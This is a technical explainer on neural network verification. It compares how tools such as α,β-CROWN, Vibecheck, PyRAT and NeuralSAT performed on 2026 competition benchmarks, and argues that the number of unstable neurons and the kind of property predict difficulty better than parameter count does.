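α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries, both those with single-pixel changes and those with changes to every input value. Ladner and colleagues do not state how many inputs vary in each query or how far each value may move. The running times give some indication of how the difficulty varies.

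| Queries, in benchmark order | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 9–26 s | 35–36 s | 35–59 s | 46–63 s |
| 16 | 1,102 s | 1,059 s | Undecided | Undecided |
| 17 | 1,051 s | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 18 | 1,103 s | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

α,β-CROWN proved most of the first 15 queries in nine or ten seconds. Its time rose to 26 seconds by the fifteenth and then jumped to more than 1,000. This pattern would make sense if the later queries let more inputs vary. When only one pixel changes, most of the neurons in the early layers see no change at all, so their values stay fixed and need no bounding. With every input free to change, nothing is fixed in advance, and the verifier has to bound the whole network.

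The best tool's last three proofs took about 90% of the average time limit. All four leading tools proved the first 15 queries, so only these last three distinguish them. The first 15 show that four independent teams can load a network of 138 million parameters and compute useful bounds for it. The evidence that a verifier can do this in more demanding cases is limited to the other three queries, two of which only one tool proved.

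No other tool decided any of the 18 queries. That includes nnenum and NNV, which list VGG-16 among the benchmarks they entered. Both use ImageStar, a method that Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues published in 2020 for passing whole sets of images through convolutional layers.

### Large networks with few inputs

The conditional generative adversarial networks (cGANs) reach 68 million parameters but have only five inputs. A cGAN has two parts that are trained against each other. In this benchmark, one part generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the other predicts whether the image is real and estimates the distance. The benchmark joins the two parts into a single network, whose inputs are the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The network generates the image internally and doesn't take it as input.

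In each query, the five inputs can vary within small ranges, and the estimated distance must stay within a slightly wider range around the requested one. α,β-CROWN proved this property for eight queries and refuted it for 12. The eight networks vary in image size and architecture, and the published results do not list which network each query concerns. The 68 million figure is the maximum across these networks, and all eight proofs might be about smaller ones.

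NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems for tasks such as predicting where a database stores a record, estimating how many records a query will return, or choosing the quality of a video stream. The properties require the prediction error to stay within limits or, for some networks, a larger input to give a larger output. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, and NeuralSAT proved 121. The networks were simplified for the competition. A database index of this kind normally uses several small networks, the first of which chooses which of the others to run. Verifiers handle such a choice badly, so the benchmark uses one larger network instead, and some of its size therefore comes from making the problem easier to verify.

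MetaRoom's 100 networks recognise objects in a room. Each query covers the images a camera would see while moving about a hundredth of a millimetre or turning a fraction of a thousandth of a degree, so every pixel may change, but only slightly. The verifier receives the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, decided 99 of the 100 queries. Because the movements are so small, this is a much weaker test than the size of the networks would suggest.

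### The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks are better evidence of what verifiers can do with large image classifiers, because they contain 400 queries in total and exclude many easy ones. All three networks are residual networks, in which shortcuts add the input of a group of layers to its output. Each has eight such groups and 17 or 19 convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected layers. The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

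Both benchmarks use random test images, excluding those that CROWN, a basic form of linear bound propagation, could prove robust on its own. They also include a small share of queries with known counterexamples, about 18%, to catch tools that make false proofs. The filtering appears to have worked, since SuperSimple, which runs CROWN and a refined version of it, proved nothing on either benchmark.

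The success rates of 80% on CIFAR-100 and 89% on TinyImageNet therefore apply to the harder images. α,β-CROWN would decide a larger share of a random sample, but how much larger is unknown because the authors do not state how many images they removed. Most of α,β-CROWN's answers here (266 of 337) are proofs, unlike the 2018 answers about the network with 107,496 ReLUs.

The open queries are probably ones where the property holds but the tools cannot prove it. Counting the best result on each benchmark, the tools found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 39 on TinyImageNet. Together these are 18% of the 400 queries, the same share that the authors say they kept. α,β-CROWN also usually found counterexamples in a little over a second, whereas many of its proofs took 20 to 30 seconds.

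These networks are atypical image classifiers because CROWN was also used during their training, which tends to make networks easier to verify with methods of the same family. The benchmark has been made easier too. The 2022 edition had four CIFAR-100 networks, and the current version keeps only two, both of medium size. The 80% figure does not cover the two that were dropped.

The authors belong to the team that developed α,β-CROWN. The same team proposed the YOLO and vision transformer benchmarks and, with others, NN4Sys. A team is likely to propose problems that suit its own tool, and the other leading tools' results suggest how much this may matter.

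| Benchmark (queries) | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (18) | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| cGAN (21) | 20 | 20 | 16 | 19 |
| NN4Sys (194) | 194 | 184 | 121 | 163 |
| MetaRoom (100) | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 160 | 158 | 137 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 177 | 178 | 136 | 110 |
| YOLO (72) | 66 | 64 | 64 | 50 |
| Vision transformers (200) | 123 | 111 | 63 | 70 |

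Vibecheck, which comes from a different university, decided one more TinyImageNet query than α,β-CROWN and two fewer CIFAR-100 queries. The high success rates are therefore not limited to α,β-CROWN, whose developers chose the queries. However, Vibecheck uses some of the same bounding techniques, so the networks may still be easier for this family of methods than for others. PyRAT, which represents sets of values differently, decided far fewer queries.

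### An object detector and two vision transformers

YOLO is a family of networks that locate objects in an image and draw a box around each one. The competition uses a simplified YOLOv2, with a much smaller network replacing its main part. It divides the image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 845 in all. The property requires at least one box to still identify the same object with sufficient confidence after any allowed change to the image. This is fairly lenient, because it can hold even if most of the boxes are wrong. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 66 of 72 queries, and no tool found a counterexample.

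The two vision transformers are among the smallest networks in the main table, yet they account for the most open queries. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to calculate how much each patch should influence the others. These two classify CIFAR-10 photographs with accuracies of about 60% and 62%. Their designers kept them small, with two or three layers and three attention heads (units that each compute attention separately). They also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values differently for each input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training.

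Attention is harder to handle than a ReLU, which becomes linear after a single split. Attention multiplies values that both depend on the input, then passes the results through softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into weights. Splitting the range of such a function tightens the bounds but never makes the function exactly linear. The usual argument for completeness, that a verifier eventually runs out of neurons to split, therefore does not apply. PyRAT's developers, for instance, claimed completeness only for ReLU networks in the description they gave Kaulen and colleagues.

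The queries allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255. They exclude every image for which basic linear bounds could prove robustness and every image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 queries and left 77 open.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned "proved" for all 200 queries in this benchmark, taking around a second for each. It received full points because no other tool had a counterexample. There is good reason to doubt this result, since ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, three of them on the ACAS Xu networks. False proofs are also unusually hard to detect here. The benchmark excludes images for which an attack found a counterexample, and its creators warn that it may therefore not expose unsound tools. Until someone checks ACT's proofs independently,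 α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure.

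## How does the kind of property change the size that can be decided?

The largest networks that verifiers have handled, such as VGG-16, were in queries about small changes to one photograph. The 2026 competition's networks have between 275 and about 4,000 parameters when a property has to hold for every state of a controlled machine within a bounded space. The table orders the main kinds of property roughly by how much of the input space a query covers. Its last two rows cover queries that compare two networks, or two runs of the same network. The sizes and counts come from Ladner and colleagues, and the last column gives α,β-CROWN's results.

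| Property | What must hold | Benchmark | Largest network | Inputs | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | f_c(x) > f_j(x) for the correct label c and every other label j, if no pixel changes by more than ε | VGG-16 | 138M | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Robustness to camera movement | The same, if each pixel stays within the range it takes during the movement | MetaRoom | 7.4M | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
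| Robustness to a learned distortion | The same for the image G(x₀, z), for every z in a small ball | Distribution shift | 855k | 792 | 72 of 72 |
| Error bounds, monotonicity | a ≤ f(x) ≤ b, or f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′ | NN4Sys | 37M | 1–308 | 194 of 194 |
| Robustness, monotonicity, output range | As above | Collins RUL | 262k | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Constraint violation | v(x) ≤ τ | ml4acopf | 680k | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
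| Safety rules | For example, some other score is lower than the score for "clear of conflict" | ACAS Xu | 13,305 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificate | If h(x) ≤ 0, then x is safe and h(x⁺) ≤ 0 | cersyve | 4k | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Lyapunov stability | V(x⁺) < V(x) if c₁ < V(x) < c₂ | LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Equivalence of two networks | f(x) and g(x) differ by at most δ | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | About 13,000 each | 5 per network | 50 of 50 |
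| Monotonicity, as a two-run query | f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′ | Monotonic ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | 5 per run | 50 of 50 |

α,β-CROWN decided every query in most rows of this table, so those rows show the largest network that someone proposed, and a larger one might also have been decidable. Control networks are also small for reasons unrelated to verification, since a controller with six inputs rarely needs millions of parameters. Better evidence of difficulty is how many tools succeed, how long they take, and how the results change when the same networks are checked for a different kind of property.

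### Small changes with a structure

Ordinary local robustness lets every pixel change independently, so it mostly covers images no camera would record. Two benchmarks use more realistic changes, in opposite ways.

In MetaRoom, the camera moves along or turns around a single axis, so the images it records form a curve through a space of 5,376 dimensions (32 × 56 pixels in three colours). The verifier's pixel ranges form a box around this curve, so a proof for the box also covers the curve. A counterexample is less informative, because it may combine pixel values from different moments of the movement into an image the camera never records. Some or all of the six counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found could be of this kind. The box may also be one reason the movements are so tiny, since it contains more impossible images as the movement grows.

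The distribution-shift benchmark keeps the structure by placing a second network, a generator, in front of the classifier. The generator takes a handwritten digit and a short code z, and produces a sheared, or slanted, version of the digit. The classifier must give the right label for every z in a ball around the average distortion for that digit. The benchmark lists 792 inputs, eight more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Each query fixes the image, so probably only those eight vary. α,β-CROWN and five other tools decided all 72 queries, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. Most of the proofs were easy, since SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 53 of the queries. Adding the generator makes the network larger, and the guarantee covers only the distortions that the generator can produce.

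### Larger changes to fewer inputs

Two of the 11 NN4Sys networks are database indexes. For each pair of intervals in a list, the network must map every key in the input interval to a position in the output interval. Some queries for the other nine networks test monotonicity, meaning a larger input must produce a larger output. α,β-CROWN proved both kinds of property, but the published figures do not show which kind of network has 37 million parameters, so it is unclear from them whether anyone has proved monotonicity at that size.

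Monotonicity is certain at 262,000 parameters or fewer, because the Collins RUL benchmark includes it. Collins Aerospace supplied three convolutional networks that use recent sensor readings to predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. The queries are of three kinds:

- Robustness queries change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity queries shift inputs by 5% to 20% in one direction from a given point.
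- "If-then" queries give a range for the inputs and require the predicted lifetime to fall within an expected range.

These changes are far larger than the 1/255 per pixel in the vision transformer benchmark, yet seven tools decided all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, probably because so few inputs change. The table lists 400 to 800 inputs, but the robustness queries vary at most 16.

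The power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, is harder for most tools. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory trained networks to predict solutions to an optimisation problem about running an electricity grid. A prediction is useful only if it respects the grid's limits, so the researchers attached a second part to each network that calculates by how much the prediction breaks them. The property is that this violation, v(x), stays below a threshold τ for all electricity demands near a given pattern. The queries cover four types of limit:

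- the power entering and leaving each node must balance
- the flow on each line must stay within its limits
- each generator's output must stay within its range
- each voltage must stay within its range.

The flow on an alternating-current line depends on sines and cosines, and the second part also contains squares and sigmoid functions. The usual argument for completeness therefore fails, as it does for attention. α,β-CROWN decided 68 of the 69 queries, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. On MetaRoom, whose largest network has about 11 times as many parameters, the same four tools were within one query of each other. The researchers had chosen the demand ranges and thresholds so that a simple gradient search would find no violation, but α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found six violations.

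### Rules for whole situations

An ACAS Xu property describes a situation, such as an intruder straight ahead and approaching, and covers every combination of inputs that fits it. Such properties are closer to what a regulator would want than local robustness, which depends on the choice of example inputs. The competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186 queries, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The queries include property 7 and the four checks of property 1 that Reluplex left unfinished in 2017.

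A comparable rule would be hard to write for an image classifier. "Intruder straight ahead" translates into ranges for five numbers, but nobody can describe every photograph of a stop sign as ranges of pixel values. Some of the gap in network size between the two groups therefore comes from the difficulty of stating the property.

A generator can partly get around this. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. In an earlier paper, other researchers had joined it to a generator, so that the inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings. The benchmark's proposers later approximated this combined network by a set of simple linear formulas, each for one part of the input space. The queries ask whether

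Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

for every x in a given part, where Ax + b is the linear formula and l and u are the allowed errors. If this holds everywhere, engineers can analyse the formulas in place of the network. Nine tools, including α,β-CROWN, decided all 60 queries about these networks of 203,000 parameters, proving 59 and refuting one.

A query can even cover a network's whole input domain when there are only two inputs. For the two-level lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters, the verifier must decide whether the output stays above or below a given number whenever both inputs are between −2 and 2. α,β-CROWN decided all 32 of these queries.

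### Safety at every step

A controller and the machine it steers form a loop. The controller reads the state x (positions and speeds, for example) and outputs an action, and the machine moves to a new state x⁺. Checking every step over hours of operation would be infeasible. A certificate reduces the problem to checking a single step, but that step must be safe whichever state in the region it starts from.

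In the cersyve benchmark, the certificate is a network h that marks a state x as safe when h(x) ≤ 0. Each state marked safe must satisfy the actual safety constraint, and the next state x⁺ must also have h(x⁺) ≤ 0. A machine that starts in this set can then never leave it, so one query guarantees safety for unlimited time. The benchmark combines the controller, the machine's behaviour, the constraint and the certificate into one network with two to six inputs.

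Three tools decided all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The designers provide a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task, so the even split might mean that the pre-trained certificates fail and the fine-tuned ones hold, but the published counts do not list the two kinds separately. SuperSimple found the same six counterexamples but proved none of the other queries, so bounds without splitting were too loose even for networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

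Lyapunov stability is a stronger requirement, because the machine must also approach a target state, such as hovering in place. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. In its standard form, the condition is

V(x⁺) < V(x) for every state x in the region except the target.

If every step lowers V, the machine ends up at the target. V is zero at the target, so a step from there cannot lower it, and close to the target a step changes V very little. The LSNC-ReLU queries therefore cover rings of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, that leave out the target. A counterexample is a state in the ring from which the next step does not lower V.

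A one-dimensional example shows why such a query can need many cases. Let V(x) be the absolute value of x, which the two-neuron network in the first section computes, and suppose each step brings the machine 10% closer to the target, so x⁺ = 0.9x. Then V(x⁺) is always 0.9 times V(x), so the condition holds. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic to check this on the ring 0.001 < V(x) < 1. Over the whole ring, V(x⁺) could be as high as 0.9 and V(x) as low as 0.001, so the verifier cannot rule out an increase in V and has to cut the ring into pieces.

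On a piece from a to b, with both positive, V(x⁺) is at most 0.9b and V(x) is at least a. The proof succeeds only if 0.9b < a, so b must be less than about 1.11a. Covering the range from 0.001 to 1 takes 66 such pieces, and the negative side needs another 66. If each step halved the distance to the target, ten pieces per side would be enough. If the ring reached zero, no finite number of pieces could cover it.

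Linear bounds settle this example with one piece per side because they reflect that V(x) and V(x⁺) depend on the same x. In a real query, the path from x to V(x⁺) runs through the controller, the model of the machine and then V, and the bounds loosen at each stage. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting the range of each of six inputs into ten parts, for example, gives a million boxes. The ring adds work because its edges depend on V. A verifier normally starts from a box that contains the ring, and for each piece of the box it must show either that the piece lies outside the ring or that V decreases there. A new technique, Clip-and-Verify, discards parts of a region that cannot contain a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN developers told Kaulen and colleagues that it cut both the size of such problems and the running time by more than half.

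The machine in LSNC-ReLU is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The six inputs are the drone's two position coordinates, its tilt angle, and the rate at which each changes. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, trained the controller and V with the method from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024). They also replaced the drone's equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines, with a small ReLU network. A proof therefore applies to this approximation, and the real drone could behave differently.

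α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 80 queries, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved a single one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall and entered every benchmark in the regular track, decided none, though it is unclear whether it ran out of time or could not process the queries. The running times are more telling. For the 16 proofs among the last 18 queries, α,β-CROWN needed 13 to 15 seconds each, while it proved most of the first 15 VGG-16 queries in nine or ten. For Vibecheck, the drone was quicker, at about 10 seconds against 35. Either way, the times are of the same order for two networks that differ in size by a factor of 500,000.

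### Comparing two networks or two runs

Some properties involve more than one input or more than one network. Monotonicity compares a network's outputs for two inputs, and equivalence compares two networks on the same input. The first version of the VNN-LIB query language allowed only one network with one input and one output, so researchers merged the networks or copies being compared into a single model file. Roy and colleagues object that merging stops a verifier from reusing bounds across copies, and that the merged file is not the one engineers deploy.

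VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and state how they are related. "Equal-to" means that two declarations refer to the same model file, which suits monotonicity. "Isomorphic-to" means that two networks have the same structure but different weights, as when engineers retrain a network or quantise it (store its weights less precisely to save memory). A query can also refer to values inside a network, such as the output of a hidden layer.

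Bounding each network's output separately can overestimate how much two networks differ. If f(x) = x and g(x) = 0.9x, with x between 0 and 1, the outputs never differ by more than 0.1. But the separate bounds, 0 to 1 for f and 0 to 0.9 for g, allow a difference of 1. To avoid this, the verifier has to track the shared input through both networks. PyRAT's developers credit their way of doing this for its results on the new queries.

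The 2026 competition included two such benchmarks based on the ACAS Xu networks, so tools can be compared on similar networks with different properties. The time limits were also similar, at 116 seconds for the standard queries and about 100 for the others. CORA is a verifier from the Technical University of Munich.

| Tool | Standard rules (186) | Isomorphic (50) | Monotonic (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
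| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 40 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 38 | 50 |
| CORA | 184 | 32 | 47 |

Three tools that had decided at least 98% of the standard queries decided only 64% to 80% of the isomorphic ones. α,β-CROWN decided all 50 isomorphic queries, proving 46 and finding counterexamples to the other four. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of either benchmark, so the allowed difference between the two networks and the range of inputs are unknown. The 46 proofs would be less impressive if the allowed difference were large or the input range narrow.

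The monotonic queries are weaker evidence that tools can prove monotonicity, because every answer was a counterexample. Tools can read a query about two runs of a network and refute it, but that may take only a quick search. The strongest evidence is still NN4Sys and Collins RUL.

VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express global robustness, which requires small changes to have little effect everywhere in the input space. The simplest version, that no small change ever alters the label, is false for any classifier that uses more than one label, because inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. A usable version must exclude inputs near the boundary or limit how far the scores may move. None of the 2026 benchmarks with a published description includes global robustness or fairness, although NNV's developers list fairness among the properties their tool can handle. Global robustness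 would be much harder to verify than local robustness. For CIFAR-10, a local query varies 3,072 values within a small radius of a known image, which keeps many neurons stable. A global query varies 6,144 values across two images, neither of which is fixed.

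## Why does the number of parameters say little about difficulty?

α,β-CROWN takes about as long on the 275-parameter drone network as on most queries about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. A complete verifier's running time is roughly the number of cases it examines multiplied by the time per case. Parameters mainly affect the time per case, which grows more or less in step with the network. The number of cases can grow exponentially, and it depends on how many neurons are unstable.

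### Counting cases

*Learning to Split* (2025) points out that a verifier never needs to split a ReLU it knows to be stable. Splitting k unstable ReLUs produces at most 2ᵏ cases, however many parameters the network has. A network with a hundred million parameters but only 10 unstable ReLUs therefore produces at most 1,024 cases, while the limit for a small network with 200 unstable ReLUs is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

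For a neuron in the first layer, a short formula shows what makes it unstable. Suppose its input is z₀ for the original image, and each pixel that may vary can move by up to ε. The neuron's input then ranges over

z₀ ± ε·Σ|wᵢ|,

where the sum covers the weights of the varying pixels only. The neuron is unstable if this range includes values on both sides of zero. Take z₀ = 1 and 784 weights of size 0.05. If every pixel may vary, the neuron becomes unstable once ε exceeds about 0.026. If only one pixel may vary, ε would have to exceed 20, which is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 1. The same effect probably explains the slow VGG-16 queries.

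Training changes both z₀ and the weights. Tjeng and colleagues report that, at ε = 0.1, a 4,804-ReLU digit classifier averaged 546 unstable ReLUs after training on attacks, but 121 after training with a provable error bound. In the second case, about 1,553 ReLUs were always active and 3,130 always inactive. The verifier also ruled out an average of 6.6 of the ten labels before the main search, which left fewer comparisons to make. The larger digit classifiers averaged 312 unstable ReLUs at a radius of ε = 0.1 and 576 at ε = 0.3.

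2ᵏ is only an upper limit on the number of cases, because good bounds can let the verifier settle a case long before it has split every unstable ReLU. For the residual network with 1,906 unstable ReLUs on average, the solver needed at most a few thousand cases per image.

### Sixty-seven million parameters and two inputs

The two-level lattice (TLL) networks show that parameter count can be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Each network evaluates N linear functions of its two inputs, takes the smallest value within each of M groups of functions, and outputs the largest of the M results. In the largest networks, N and M are both 64. A linear function of two inputs has three coefficients, so 192 coefficients and a 64 × 64 table of group memberships describe the whole network.

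The model files are far larger because many verifiers accept only fully connected networks. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, who proposed the benchmark, therefore stacked the separate calculations into full weight matrices that are mostly zeros, which gives the networks up to 67 million parameters.

Having two inputs also makes it practical to split the input region. Cutting both sides of the input square into 100 parts gives 10,000 small squares, which a GPU can bound in batches. For a CIFAR-10 image, cutting each of the 3,072 input ranges just once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. (With the number of inputs fixed, the number of linear pieces grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.)

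Five tools answered all 32 TLL queries in the 2026 competition, with 20 proofs and 12 counterexamples. One of them, SobolBox, uses sampling, so even sampling was enough to get every answer right in two dimensions. But nnenum, a complete verifier without GPU support, produced only three of the 20 proofs.

### The same function, but harder to verify

It is also possible to make a query harder without changing what the network computes. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, present a tool, ReluSplitter, that replaces stable neurons with unstable ones. It relies on the fact that any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). A neuron ReLU(z) can therefore be rewritten as

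ReLU(ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ)

for any number τ. If τ lies strictly between the neuron's lower and upper limits, both inner ReLUs are unstable.

In their example, z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2, so z lies between 3 and 7 and the neuron is always active. With τ = 4.5, the two new neurons receive z − τ, which ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, and τ − z, which ranges from −2.5 to 1.5. The network already had two unstable neurons, so the maximum number of cases rises from 2² to 2⁴. Half of the 16 are redundant because the new neurons' inputs are always each other's negatives, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately must do extra work to rule them out.

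The rewriting also makes the network larger, so Li and Nguyen built a control version of each network with the same extra neurons but no added instability. They started with queries that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes and allowed three times as long for the rewritten versions. The table gives running times as multiples of the original time.

| Networks (queries) | Verifier | Control, mean | Destabilised, mean | Destabilised, median | Destabilised, maximum |
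|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156) | α,β-CROWN | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| ACAS Xu (156) | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected (41) | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.1 | 150 |
| MNIST, fully connected (41) | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 66 |
| Oval21, convolutional (86) | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 26 |
| Oval21, convolutional (86) | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 46 |
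| SRI ResNet, residual (67) | α,β-CROWN | 4.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 186 |
| SRI ResNet, residual (67) | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 79 |

In seven of the eight rows, the extra neurons alone changed the mean time by less than 15%. The exception is α,β-CROWN on the residual networks, which solved both the original and the destabilised versions quickly but timed out on some control versions. Li and Nguyen do not explain why.

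The medians are much lower than the means because many queries were so easy that loading the software took most of the time. The effect was larger on harder queries, but the time limit kept some of it from being measured. When Li and Nguyen reran 55 destabilised queries that had timed out, with a 20-minute limit, only seven finished. Verifiers can now solve at least some of these problems. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 120 queries in a benchmark that mixes original and destabilised networks.

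Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. They had NeuralSAT spend part of its time checking whether neurons had become stable during the search. With this check, NeuralSAT solved more of 51 difficult digit-classification queries and took less time overall, even though the check stabilised few neurons on average.

### Six classifiers and 60,000 queries

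TLL and ReluSplitter networks are artificial. The certified-training benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen contributed to the 2026 competition tests the effect of size on realistic image classifiers. It uses six networks with the CNN-7 architecture, three of standard width and three wider. Kaulen trained them with MTL-IBP, a method that combines the error on attacked images with an error bound from interval arithmetic. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (10,000 per network), and the timeouts were spread very unevenly across the networks.

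In the table, "proved" is the share of all images that the network labels correctly and that α,β-CROWN proved robust. The last column, calculated from the others, gives timeouts as a share of the images for which α,β-CROWN had no counterexample.

| Dataset and ε | Width | Correct | Proved | Timeouts | Timeouts, no counterexample known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 9.1% |
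| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 3.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 7.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 12.4% |

Widening the CIFAR-10 network more than doubled the timeouts at ε = 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. The wide network trained for 2/255 timed out about 11 times as often as the one trained for 8/255, although both have the same architecture. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable in a fixed network, but these networks were trained separately, each for its own radius.

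Part of the explanation is that the networks for 8/255 are much less accurate. A mislabelled image is already a counterexample, so the verifier doesn't need to search for one. About 43% of the images were mislabelled at 8/255, compared with 16% at 2/255. α,β-CROWN also found counterexamples for about twice as many correctly labelled images at 8/255 as at 2/255. In total, about 63% of the queries for the standard network had a counterexample at 8/255, compared with 27% at 2/255.

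This explains only some of the gap. Even among images without a known counterexample, the wide network timed out on 19.2% at 2/255 and 3.7% at 8/255. The rest is probably due to training. Interval bounds widen as ε grows, so at 8/255 training has to restrict the network severely to get any useful bound. It can do this by shrinking weights and keeping neurons stable, which lowers accuracy. Extra width would then add mostly stable neurons. At 2/255 the restriction is looser, which seems to have let the wider network become both more accurate and harder to verify. Counts of unstable neurons would test this explanation, but the benchmark's description does not include them.

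The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which of the two networks at 2/255 is more robust. The true share of images that are correctly labelled and robust is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network, and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for almost the same number of correctly labelled images in both, 1,092 for the standard network and 1,076 for the wide one.

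For the competition, Kaulen selected ten queries per network, including three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. With a time limit averaging six minutes, α,β-CROWN missed at least four queries that it had previously decided, as well as queries on which it had timed out before.

### How many answers needed a search?

SuperSimple's performance gives a rough idea of how much exact search contributes to the competition's results, because the tool looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits. It is also Kaulen's work, and it ran on a machine without a GPU.

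SuperSimple decided 1,551 of the 3,373 regular-track queries, 49% as many as α,β-CROWN, the best complete verifier. So about half of α,β-CROWN's answers did not require a complete verifier. But 823 of the 1,551 come from the benchmark on small sentence classifiers, and without it the proportion drops to 35%.

The 1,551 excludes 14 SuperSimple results that the organisers marked as incorrect. All 14 concern networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers. These were not necessarily false proofs, because the organisers also mark a result as incorrect when a counterexample is missing.

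For proofs alone, the share was only 27%. The share that needed splitting is probably well below the remaining 73%, though the published results don't include a figure. SuperSimple has no listed results on eight of the 24 benchmarks, including VGG-16, where most of α,β-CROWN's proofs were quick and may have needed little or no search. Three benchmarks also left out easy proofs by excluding queries that CROWN could prove.

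The next table compares the two tools' proofs on nine benchmarks, ordered by the size of each benchmark's largest network. It leaves out the filtered and synthetic benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Largest network | α,β-CROWN proofs | SuperSimple proofs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | 37M | 194 | 26 | 13% |
| Malware classification | 1.5M | 121 | 120 | 99% |
| CORA image classifiers | 1.1M | 25 | 21 | 84% |
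| Distribution shift | 855k | 64 | 53 | 83% |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 680k | 62 | 17 | 27% |
| LinearizeNN | 203k | 59 | 14 | 24% |
| ACAS Xu | 13k | 139 | 54 | 39% |
| Sentence classification | 4k | 418 | 161 | 39% |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 4k | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The ratio does not rise steadily down the table, as it would if parameters determined difficulty. Bounds without splitting were enough to prove nearly all queries about malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, but none about safety certificates with 4,000 or fewer. The certificate queries cover a whole space of states.

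### Which measures predict difficulty?

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tested several predictors of difficulty. It ran five verifiers on 225 new queries, whose properties hold by mathematical construction, and 120 queries from older benchmarks. In one family of networks, the early layers map every allowed input to the same point, so the later layers can be any size without affecting the answer. Four of the verifiers decided all five queries of this kind, in four to six seconds on average.

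For each query, the researchers estimated five quantities:

- the smallest lead of the correct label over any other label among sampled inputs
- the gap between that lead and the lower bound from interval arithmetic, relative to the lead
- the fraction of neurons that are unstable
- the number of different linear behaviours among the samples
- the effective gradient dimension, which measures how many inputs the result is sensitive to.

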